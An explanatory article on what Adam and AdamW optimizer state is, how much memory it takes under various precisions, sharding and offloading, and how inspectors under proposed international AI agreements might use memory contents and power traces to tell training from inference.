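# Optimizer state as a legal and physical marker of neural network training

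## What optimizer state is and why an agreement might refer to it

Optimizer state is the set of numbers, other than the weights themselves, that a neural network training program carries over from one weight update to the next. (Some accounts also count the master weights, a second copy of the weights in higher precision, so their figures are larger.) AdamW, a variant of Adam, is still the standard choice for training large language models, as Ranganath reports in *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), and it keeps two such numbers for every weight. A finished model can run without optimizer state, so a chip that holds it is probably training something, or was until recently. This could matter in law because some proposed international agreements would restrict training new AI models but let people keep running old ones, and inspectors would need to tell which a chip is doing.

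### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training means changing the weights so that the network does better on some objective, which for a language model is usually predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text. A large training run takes many thousands of steps, and each step goes through the same phases.

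In the forward pass, the program feeds a batch of text into the network. Each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program then computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual next token. The loss on a token is about 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%.

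The backward pass calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss would change if the weight moved a little. A gradient of 4 means that raising the weight by a thousandth would raise the loss by about four thousandths, so the weight should come down. The calculation starts from the loss and works through the layers in reverse. At each layer it produces the gradient for the layer's own weights and the gradient for the layer's input, which the preceding layer's calculation needs. The backward pass therefore takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone trying to hide a training run. The backward pass also needs most of the forward pass's intermediate results (the activations), so a training program has to keep them in memory,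 while inference can discard most of them as it goes. *MONET* (2026), a paper on modelling training hardware, describes this difference.

The update comes last. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, modifies the weights. The learning rate, a small number by which the optimizer multiplies every change, partly determines how far each weight moves. The program then no longer needs the gradients and activations, and the next training step overwrites them. The program keeps the new weights and any optimizer state.

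The update step accounts for very little of the arithmetic in training. For each token, the forward pass uses roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses roughly four. With a million tokens in the batch, the program performs about six million operations per weight before the update, which adds perhaps a dozen more. The optimizer therefore adds almost nothing to the total counted under a legal threshold based on operations.

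Inference runs only a network's forward pass, with the weights held fixed. A language model takes in a text and produces probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the pass again, without computing any gradients. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing AI providers, represents training with parameters and an optimizer state for every layer, both indexed by the step, and inference with one fixed set of parameters.

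Inference also carries some data from pass to pass. The program stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole text for each new token. This cache can take up a great deal of memory, but it is specific to the text being processed and isn't used to change the weights. Full memory is therefore not a sign of training by itself, and an inspector would have to know what kind of data the memory holds.

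### What an optimizer keeps

Ranganath writes the general optimizer as a rule with three main inputs: the present weights, the present gradient, and a term for the optimizer state. The simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, does without the last of these:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a single weight starts at 1.00, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradients in three successive steps are 4, 4 and −2, plain gradient descent moves the weight to 0.60, then to 0.20, then back up to 0.40. The third move depends only on the third gradient. The two earlier gradients changed the weight, but plain gradient descent keeps no other record of them.

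Momentum, the classic refinement, replaces the gradient in that formula with a running average of the gradients. In the simplest version, the average starts at zero, and each step adds half of the old average to half of the new gradient. Developers usually let the average change more slowly, but using half keeps the arithmetic simple. The table applies both rules to the same three gradients. In a real run, the gradients under the two rules would soon differ, because each gradient depends on the weight's value after the last step.

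| Step | Gradient | Weight under plain gradient descent | Running average | Weight under momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

At the third step the two rules use the same gradient but move the weight in opposite directions. Momentum still lowers the weight because the gradient has changed sign but the average has not. This inertia is useful because each gradient comes from one small batch of text and is noisy, and averaging damps the back-and-forth. Ranganath writes momentum as a decaying sum instead, which would produce exactly the same weights here with half the learning rate.

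The running average is optimizer state. If someone stops the machine after the second step and saves only the weight, plain gradient descent can resume as before, but momentum has to restart its average from zero. The third gradient then brings the average to −1, and the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.60 instead of falling to 0.45. Developers who want to resume a run later therefore save the optimizer state along with the weights.

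The state is a poor record of what happened during training. The final 0.5 is half of −2 plus a quarter of 4 plus an eighth of 4, but countless other sequences of gradients would give the same value, so an inspector could not work back from it to the gradients. The state is large, however, because in a real network the optimizer keeps a running average for every weight. Adam also keeps a second average for each weight, of the squared gradients.

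### Why an agreement would have to tell training from inference

Proposals to govern AI through its hardware rely on the fact that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a scientific advisory board, gives three reasons: computing hardware can be detected, people can be denied access to it, and its quantity can be measured, both in memory and in operations per second. However, an inspector cannot determine from these properties what a given chip is computing.

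That is the main question for one family of proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using models made before the agreement, but could not train them further by more than 10^23 FLOP. The drafters reason that stopping large modifications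 is feasible, but stopping use is not, because the weights of many such models are already public.

The same chips can do both the permitted and the banned work, so the draft would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors at the declared facilities would carry out what the drafters call chip-use verification, which starts with determining whether the chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. Rahman and Tajdari reduce this to whether or not each monitored chip is training.

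If inspectors cannot answer that question, they still have the crude option of cutting the power to the whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that this would remain reliable when everything else left doubt. They argue that reliable checks on chip activity would make a shutdown unnecessary, so permitted work could continue and governments would be more willing to sign.

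Such checks are harder to make work against a hostile operator. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart assume that the inspected party is a state with ample means to deceive, so they expect it to be difficult to classify what chips are doing from outward measures such as power draw. They would combine several methods and require a data centre to show that, once inspectors had verified most of its chip-hours, too few remained for a large forbidden training run. A marker of training would help inspectors identify which chip-hours were spent on training.

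Finding optimizer state would not settle whether anyone had broken the rules. The draft permits small runs, and a permitted run with AdamW keeps the same kind of state as a banned one, so an inspector would still have to establish how much training had gone on. A marker of training is also useful only while training is what the parties want to restrict. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a dependable boundary for regulation, partly because models can gain capability from extra computation at inference, without any change to their weights. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this, writing that controls would have to cover inference too once there is a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

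### Three jobs for the marker

Such an agreement could refer to optimizer state in three ways. Each needs its own test, because a marker that is adequate for one purpose may be useless for another.

Optimizer state could form part of the legal definition of training. Scher and colleagues do not use it this way. Their limits count operations, and their definitions mention optimizers only in a list of methods for creating the most capable models. With a definition based on optimizer state, an inspector could look for it in a chip's memory on the day of a visit, while an operation count depends on records covering the whole run. But such a definition could miss some training. In the example with one weight, plain gradient descent took the weight from 1.00 to 0.40 and kept nothing except the weight. A definition that required optimizer state would not count this as training, so an operator could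 leave the scope of the treaty by switching to an optimizer that keeps no state, if the network still learned well enough.

Optimizer state is easier to use as evidence that training took place, since evidence need not cover every case. If inspectors found it on a chip declared for inference, the operator would have to explain why it was there. Its absence would prove much less, because the operator might have used an optimizer that keeps no state or cleared the memory before the visit. Inspectors could also look for the update step itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and found that the update step was the most distinctive feature of training. Either kind of evidence can be present without the other. Plain gradient descent has an update step but leaves no optimizer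 state, while a saved file from an old run contains optimizer state even though no chip is updating anything.

Finally, optimizer state may already be an unstated assumption behind a limit on memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) expands the institute's class of clusters that owners must register, adding any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. This is meant to hinder evaders who would spread a large training run over many small, unregistered clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates that the limit would reduce the largest model that fits on one such cluster in these runs from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

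For a model with 91 billion parameters, 1,280 gigabytes is about 14 bytes per parameter. At the common precision of two bytes each, the weights would take up only 182 gigabytes, and 1,280 gigabytes could hold the weights of a 640-billion-parameter model for inference. Most of the 14 bytes are presumably for data that only training needs, such as gradients and optimizer state. Rahman does not mention the optimizer when arguing for the limit. If a developer can train with an optimizer that needs fewer bytes per parameter, a larger model will fit below the limit.

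## How Adam builds its state and how much memory it takes

Adam keeps the running average of gradients that momentum uses and adds a second running average, which tracks how large each weight's gradients tend to be. Gradients in one part of a language model can be much larger than in another, so no single learning rate suits every weight. Adam therefore divides each weight's step by the usual size of that weight's gradients. The name comes from "adaptive moment estimation" (Kingma and Ba, 2014, *Adam*). In statistics, the mean of a quantity is its first moment and the mean of its square is its second raw moment, and Adam estimates both for the gradient of every weight.

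### The update, with numbers

At each step the backward pass supplies a gradient g for the weight. Adam first updates its two moment estimates, m and v, which both start at zero:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

It then corrects both for having started at zero, where t is the number of the step:

m̂ = m ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v ÷ (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Finally it changes the weight:

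new weight = old weight − α × m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, so each new gradient is added to m with a weight of 0.1, and its square is added to v with a weight of 0.001. The learning rate α is 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny number that mainly prevents division by zero. The bias correction matters most at the start. After one step, m is a tenth of the gradient, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores the full gradient. For v, the correction takes several thousand steps to fade.

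The table follows one weight through two steps with these defaults. It starts at 1.00, and the gradients are 4 and −2.

| Step | Gradient | m | v | m̂ | √v̂ | Change | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.0160 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.00100 | 0.99900 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.16 | 0.0200 | 0.84 | 3.16 | −0.00027 | 0.99873 |

In the first step m̂ and √v̂ are equal, so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate. A gradient of 400 or 0.04 would have moved it by the same amount, because multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged. In the second step m is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−2), or 0.16. The average is still positive, so the weight keeps falling, but by only about a quarter of the learning rate, because the two gradients have opposite signs.

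Adam has to keep both numbers from the first step to the second. If only m were lost in between, the weight would rise by 0.00033 instead of falling. If only v were lost, the weight would fall by 0.00060, more than twice as far as it should. If both were lost and the step count were reset to zero, Adam would treat −2 as its first gradient and raise the weight by the full 0.001.

Adam cannot recompute its lost state from the current gradient. Kingma and Ba write v as a sum over the squares of all past gradients, with each square counting slightly less at every step. At the default rate, a gradient's contribution halves in about 690 steps. Without v, the program would have to store hundreds of old gradients for every weight, or rerun the batches that produced them. *AdamPM* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the memory cost to the running average of the squared gradient, which needs permanent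 storage, while the squared gradient itself is temporary.

AdamW changes one thing, which is how the optimizer keeps weights from growing too large. The older method added a small multiple of the weight to its gradient. Adam then divided that addition by √v̂ along with everything else, so weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the shrinkage out of the gradient and applied it to the weight directly. On image recognition this cut Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms. The usual form of the rule is:

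new weight = old weight − α × m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε) − α × λ × old weight

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With that value, the first step in the example would take the weight to 0.9989 instead of 0.9990. The extra term needs only the current weight, so AdamW stores the same two numbers per weight as Adam. Everything below about memory applies to both.

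### Bytes per parameter

Kingma and Ba listed "little memory requirements" among Adam's advantages, which was fair for the networks of 2014. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, or perhaps two million weights, so m and v would have taken about 16 megabytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, m and v take 560 gigabytes.

A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so if a program keeps everything in 32 bits, the weight, m and v together take 12 bytes, three times the weight alone. This is why Adam is commonly said to roughly triple memory. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, count the same way, with three stored values per weight for AdamW, two for momentum and one for plain gradient descent. The ratio is the same at any precision, as long as all three numbers share it. Ji and colleagues estimate that a 1.3-billion-parameter model with everything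 in 16 bits takes 7.48 gigabytes, a third of it for weights. These counts exclude the gradients, which raise the total to four times the weights alone.

Most large training runs use mixed precision instead. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take half the space, while the optimizer works in 32 bits. This requires a 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master weights. The optimizer updates this copy, then rounds it to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

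The example shows why the second copy is necessary. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most language models use, the closest number below 1 is about 0.996. Adam's first step takes the weight from 1 to 0.999, which rounds back to 1. If the program has kept the 0.999, the second step takes it to 0.9987, which also rounds to 1. A program that stored only the 16-bit weight would lose both updates and every later update of this size. With master weights, the small changes add up, and the 16-bit copy moves to 0.996 once the 32-bit value drops below about 0.998.

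Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, introduced 32-bit master weights after finding that updating 16-bit weights directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy in a Mandarin speech model. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, checked twelve open codebases for training robot-control models and found that four still train full weight matrices without a 32-bit copy in a default or documented recipe. In Singh's own runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to 16-bit weights. At a tenth of the default learning rate, one model succeeded at 4.3% of its tasks without the copy, compared with 49.3% with it. At the default rate, it succeeded at 59.3% without the copy and 69.5% with it. Leaving out master weights therefore harms training by an amount that depends on the settings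 but doesn't prevent it, so an inspector could not count on finding them.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard breakdown of memory for mixed-precision training with Adam. Each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master weight and 4 for each of the two moment estimates. *ZeRO* counts the master weight as optimizer state, which makes the state 12 bytes per parameter instead of 8. The table compares this breakdown with inference and three other ways of running Adam, and gives the total for a model with 70 billion parameters.

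| Bytes per parameter | Inference, 16-bit | Training, all 32-bit | Training, mixed precision | Mixed precision, no master weights | Training, all 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | – | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Master weight | – | – | 4 | – | – |
| First moment (m) | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Second moment (v) | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
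| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 1,120 GB | 840 GB | 560 GB |

Mixed precision saves nothing on this part of the memory, because the master weights take up as much memory as the shorter weights and gradients free. It does reduce the memory needed for activations and speed up training. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the 12-byte version. Singh's faulty recipes in effect use the all-16-bit version, because the standard AdamW in PyTorch, the most common training software, stores m and v in the same format as the weights it receives. Other optimizers store the moments in even fewer bits.

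An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 70-billion-parameter model fits on two for inference but needs at least fourteen for training by the standard estimate. Measurements agree fairly well with that estimate. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, memory use fell by 15.7 gigabytes. Two 32-bit moments per weight would account for 13.6 gigabytes of that drop.

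### Where the state sits

Training takes eight times the memory of inference across a whole run, but an inspector who reads the memory use of a single chip may see nothing close to that ratio.

One reason is that activations come on top of the 16 bytes per parameter and vary far more than the state does, depending on how much text the program processes at once and how many intermediate results it keeps. For GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate 24 gigabytes for the 16 bytes per parameter and about 60 for activations. If the program discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, which takes about a third more computation, the activations shrink to 8 gigabytes. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a breakdown for DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion parameters, on 256 chips. Before any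 memory savings, each chip would need 131 gigabytes for activations, 36.4 for weights and gradients, and 32.1 for the optimizer state including master weights. The optimizer state, which is 12 bytes per parameter divided among the 256 chips, is only 16% of the total.

That division among chips is called sharding. Data parallelism is the simplest way to train on many chips. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch, and averages its gradients with the others. Every chip also holds the same optimizer state, which wastes memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed the duplication in three stages. In the first, each chip keeps the state for only its share of the weights, updates that share, and sends the new weights to the others. The second stage also divides the gradients, and the third divides the weights themselves, so chips must fetch each layer from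 one another just before they use it. PyTorch's version of the full scheme is Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP).

Training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips without sharding takes 120 gigabytes per chip for weights, gradients and optimizer state. The three stages of sharding reduce this to 31.4, 16.6 and 1.9 gigabytes, respectively. The first two stages don't increase communication between chips, and the third increases it by half, so developers of large models have good reason to shard even if no one is inspecting them. On 1,024 chips with only the first stage, each chip would hold 30 gigabytes of weights and gradients but less than 0.1 gigabytes of optimizer state, including master weights. An inspector who sampled one chip could easily overlook the optimizer state. It still totals 12 bytes per parameter across the cluster, but to find that total the inspector would have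 to add up the memory of all the chips and know which of them were working together.

Offloading goes further and moves the state off the AI chips. A server also contains ordinary processors (CPUs) with their own memory, which is slower and cheaper than the memory on an AI chip and usually larger. The optimizer state can be kept there because the forward and backward passes don't use it. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) used this to train models ten times larger on a single chip. In the procedure described in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), the CPU copies the current weights to the AI chip, and the chip runs both passes and sends the gradients back as they become ready. The CPU then runs Adam on the state in its own memory, so the chip never holds m or v. If the CPU's memory is also too small, the state can be stored on disks. In *ZeRO-Infinity*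 (2021), the CPU fetches the state from disk in chunks, updates each chunk and writes it back. *MLP-Offload* (2025) does this faster for models of 40 to 280 billion parameters.

Yuan and colleagues' system keeps even the weights off the chip until they are needed. It loads them one layer at a time and releases each layer after use. In one test, the team added layers to grow a model from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, and the memory allocated on the chip stayed at 3.83 gigabytes. They also trained a model with 120 billion parameters on one H200, with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory beside it. *OOM* (2026) reports training 122 billion parameters on four H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model would take up 1,952 gigabytes, while the four chips have 320 gigabytes in total.

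An evader who offloads would still need many chips for a large run, because offloading adds no computing power. Yuan and colleagues' system sustained a little over 250 trillion operations per second on one chip with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one chip would take more than twelve years to reach the 10^23 operations that MIRI's draft agreement allows for further training of an existing model. *SlideDP* (2026) notes that when several chips offload at once, they compete for the same ordinary memory and the same connections to it. But an inspector who looked only at the AI chips would find no optimizer state on them.

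### A serving chip that is just as full

Inference fills memory too, because the key-value cache grows with every token of every conversation in progress. A larger cache lets the chip handle more conversations at once, so operators give the cache whatever memory the weights leave free. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, where the weights take about 65% and most of the rest is available for the cache.

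That paper introduced vLLM, now a widely used program for serving models. According to its documentation, vLLM may use 90% of a chip's memory by default. It subtracts what the weights and other fixed items need and reserves the rest for the cache before any requests arrive. The chip's reported memory use is therefore about 90% whether the server is busy or idle. vLLM separately reports how much of the cache is in use, as a thread on its user forum, *Active vs Reserved GPU Memory*, explains, but that number comes from the operator's own software.

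On an Nvidia GH200 chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, vLLM reserves 86.4 gigabytes by default to serve a 7-billion-parameter model. The weights take about 15 gigabytes of that, and the cache takes most of the rest. Yuan and colleagues measured almost the same amount, 86.5 gigabytes, when they trained a model of that size on the same type of chip, using texts of about 8,000 tokens. Activations took up most of the training chip's memory, and the optimizer state was in the server's ordinary memory.

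Keeping the optimizer state on the chip would not have made the memory reading more informative. A model with 5 billion parameters needs 80 gigabytes by the standard accounting, so with 6.4 gigabytes of activations its reading would also be 86.4. An operator could match a particular figure by changing the length or number of texts in each batch. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, such changes moved the reading between 62 and 88 gigabytes.

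### Amount, contents and access

A site whose chips, servers and disks hold less than 1,120 gigabytes in total cannot train a 70-billion-parameter model by the standard recipe. Having or using more memory than that does not show that the site is training, because a serving cluster of the same size would fill its memory with cache.

Adam's state is recognisable partly by its size, because the first and second moments, m and v, are two arrays that each have exactly as many entries as the weights. The size of the key-value cache depends on the text instead. A server might also hold several versions of one model, which would be arrays of the right size, but about half of a model's weights are negative, whereas v is an average of squares and has no negative entries. The two moments also constrain each other. Singh proves that m̂ can never exceed 7.3 times √v̂ at Adam's default decay rates, or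 1.165 times if β₂ is 0.95, a common choice for language models. Two unrelated arrays with billions of entries would almost certainly violate this limit somewhere. An inspector who could read the memory could therefore recognise Adam's state with some confidence, provided the operator had not encrypted it and the inspector also looked in the ordinary memory and on the disks.

The pattern of memory access also distinguishes training from serving, and checking it doesn't require reading the stored values. A serving program reads the weights without changing them, adds to the cache with each token, and frees that space when the conversation ends. A training program rewrites every weight, along with m and v, at the end of each step. Offloading moves the rewriting of m and v to another part of the server, but gradients must still leave the chip and new weights must still reach it at every step,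 whatever the optimizer. The access pattern is therefore evidence of training in general, and the stored values can add evidence that the optimizer is Adam or something close to it.

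## The physical traces of the update step

Each time a training program updates the weights, the chip's power draw drops for a fraction of a second. This happens because the update mostly moves numbers into and out of memory, while the forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy. An inspector can measure the drop without reading anything in memory. In 2026 researchers used this drop and related signals to tell training from inference, and two studies reached accuracies of 97% and 98%. These results are good evidence that outsiders can detect training, but much weaker evidence about optimizer state, because most of what the researchers measured would probably remain if the optimizer kept no state.

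### Why power dips during the update

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, so its speed depends on its memory bandwidth (how much data it can read or write per second) as well as on its arithmetic. NVIDIA's *H200 GPU Datasheet* (2024) lists a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200 and a peak of 1,671 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the NVL version of the chip. The peak figure assumes a shortcut for matrices in which half the entries are zero, and on ordinary matrices the peak is about 835 trillion. The chip therefore has to perform about 174 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

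The forward pass meets this requirement easily, because it uses each weight for every token in the batch. With 4,096 tokens, the chip can perform about 8,192 operations for each two-byte weight it fetches. The optimizer performs only about a dozen operations per weight, regardless of the number of tokens, and Adam moves 28 bytes to do them, which is less than half an operation per byte.

*NOVAK* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, counts seven memory accesses per weight in an Adam-type update. The update reads the gradient, the weight, m and v, then writes the new weight, m and v. At four bytes each, the accesses total 28 bytes. The total is the same in mixed precision, because the 16-bit gradient saves two bytes and writing the 16-bit copy of the weight adds two.

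The table below is an original calculation, not a published measurement. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it applies the same count to plain gradient descent and divides the bytes by the H200's bandwidth. That model needs 128 gigabytes at the standard 16 bytes per parameter, so it just fits on one H200.

| Bytes moved per weight | Adam, mixed precision | Plain gradient descent, with master weights | Plain gradient descent, 16-bit weights only |
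| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Read weight | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Read m and v | 8 | – | – |
| Write master weight | 4 | 4 | – |
| Write m and v | 8 | – | – |
| Write 16-bit weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 6 |
| Shortest possible update, 8 billion parameters | 47 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms |

Real updates take longer, because no program uses the full bandwidth. Many programs also split the update into separate operations and write intermediate results to memory after each one. *NOVAK* puts the total at about 20 memory accesses per weight instead of seven, which would increase Adam's update time from 47 milliseconds to more than 130.

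For comparison, the forward and backward passes on 4,096 tokens take about 200 trillion operations with this model, or 0.24 seconds at the chip's peak and perhaps twice that in practice. Adam's update would then take roughly 9 to 17% of the step, and plain gradient descent's 2 to 8%. These shares shrink as the batch grows, since the update takes the same time however much text the program has processed. Braga, Kemme and colleagues timed the phases on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026). Six language models with up to 8 billion parameters spent 29–34% of each step on the forward pass, 58–65% on the backward pass, and 3–11% on the update together with the exchange of data between chips.

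The update involves little arithmetic. An H200 NVL could finish Adam's calculations for 8 billion weights in under 2 of the update's 47 milliseconds. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language-model hardware, estimates that each operation takes about 18 times as much energy as one in matrix multiplication, for which the chip has special circuits. Even so, arithmetic would draw less than a tenth of the power it draws in the forward pass. The memory works at full speed, and moving a byte to or from it takes about eight times as much energy as using the small stores beside the arithmetic units. The chip's power draw therefore falls during the update but stays above idle.

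Power also drops during events other than the update step. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of Nvidia chips every tenth of a second during 1,788 training runs and 405 serving runs. Power fell much further when a training program paused to save its progress to disk than during ordinary training. During serving, power was high while the chip processed a prompt and lower while it generated the answer. Generating text one token at a time resembles an update because the chip fetches all the weights and does little computation with them, so an inspector who looked only for low power would confuse the two.

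The dip also gets shorter when many chips share the work. If 1,024 H200s divide the optimizer state of a 70-billion-parameter model among them, each updates about 68 million weights, which takes as little as 0.4 milliseconds. In such a run, the visible drop in power comes mainly from communication, as the chips stop computing to exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre whose power rises and falls with this cycle about once a second. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of inference, using a meter that takes only two readings a second. The paper notes that the method detects a regular schedule, so any other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. Chips have to exchange gradients whichever optimizer they use, so this signal carries no information about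 the optimizer state.

### How well detectors recognise training

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the dip most directly, with a current probe clamped around the power cable of an H200 NVL. The inspector can own such a probe, and the operator cannot change its readings with software. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million samples a second. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training: ordinary training of all the weights, training of an adapter (a small set of weights added to the frozen original ones), and training that adds up the gradients of several batches before each update. The other 250 covered an idle chip and 24 non-AI tasks, such as sorting.

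The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 30 features of each recording. Most of the features describe how fluctuations in the current are spread across frequencies, and none depends on the size of the current. The forest correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or other work, even though the models in the test were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so slower and cheaper equipment would have worked nearly as well.

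In these recordings the update appeared as a short quiet stretch, in which the current fluctuated less. The probe responds to changes in the current, not to its steady level. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote a separate rule to find this dip. The rule averages the strength of the fluctuations over 20-millisecond windows and compares the lowest average with the median for the whole recording. If the lowest is a fifth of the median, for example, the dip has a depth of 0.8. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the forest had labelled it as inference, the dip is deeper than a threshold (between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version of the detector), and more than half of the remaining fluctuation is below 10 kilohertz. The frequency condition helps to exclude idle chips, which are also quiet but fluctuate mostly at high frequencies.

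The researchers chose the threshold so that the rule would raise no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested the rule on others, it raised a few. A more serious doubt is that their inference runs only processed prompts. They did not test text generation, the kind of inference most like an update.

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. Once a second they collected nine numbers: power, temperature, memory used, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the chip was, and the data traffic in each direction between the chip and the server. They did this in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right in 98.2% of cases and mistook about 3% of other work for training. It was more than 99% accurate on each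 type of chip when they trained it only on the other eight, so an inspector might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

The readings come from software that the operator controls, so the method works only if the hardware prevents tampering. Rahman and Tajdari checked that the chips report power accurately when nobody tampers with the readings. They connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and found that, in ordinary work, each extra watt reported by the chip corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the wall.

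Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes one reading a second, which is too slow to show the shape of an update that lasts 47 milliseconds, so it must rely mostly on slower patterns, such as the rhythm of power over many steps. Some of its features measure how much memory use changes during the first 30 seconds of a run and how long it takes to level off. These features are the closest any of the studies came to measuring optimizer state. PyTorch's AdamW doesn't create its optimizer state, m and v, until the first update, so memory use rises at that point. But gradients and activations also appear during the first step, and Rahman and Tajdari did not separate their contributions. The version they propose for real use ignores the absolute amount of memory when distinguishing training from inference.

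Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed that an inspector can do without such examples. The operator declares what a chip will be doing, the inspector records its current while it does only that, and a monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recordings. Kimpson fitted the monitor to recordings of an H200 NVL that was sitting idle, or was processing prompts or generating text with a small language model of 168 million parameters.

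Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training among the declared inference on a separate day, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four were cut off by the end of a recording. The monitor caught all of the other 188, usually about three seconds after the training began, though Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that started when the alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip generated text for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. There were no alarms during the text generation, but half an hour is too short to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about six an hour.

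The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings used to build it. When Kimpson included ordinary training as 7% of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor raised no alarm during a later run of ordinary training. An inspector would therefore have to be sure that the chip was doing only declared work while the recordings were made. The recordings would also have to cover more than one session, because a simpler model that Kimpson fitted to a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

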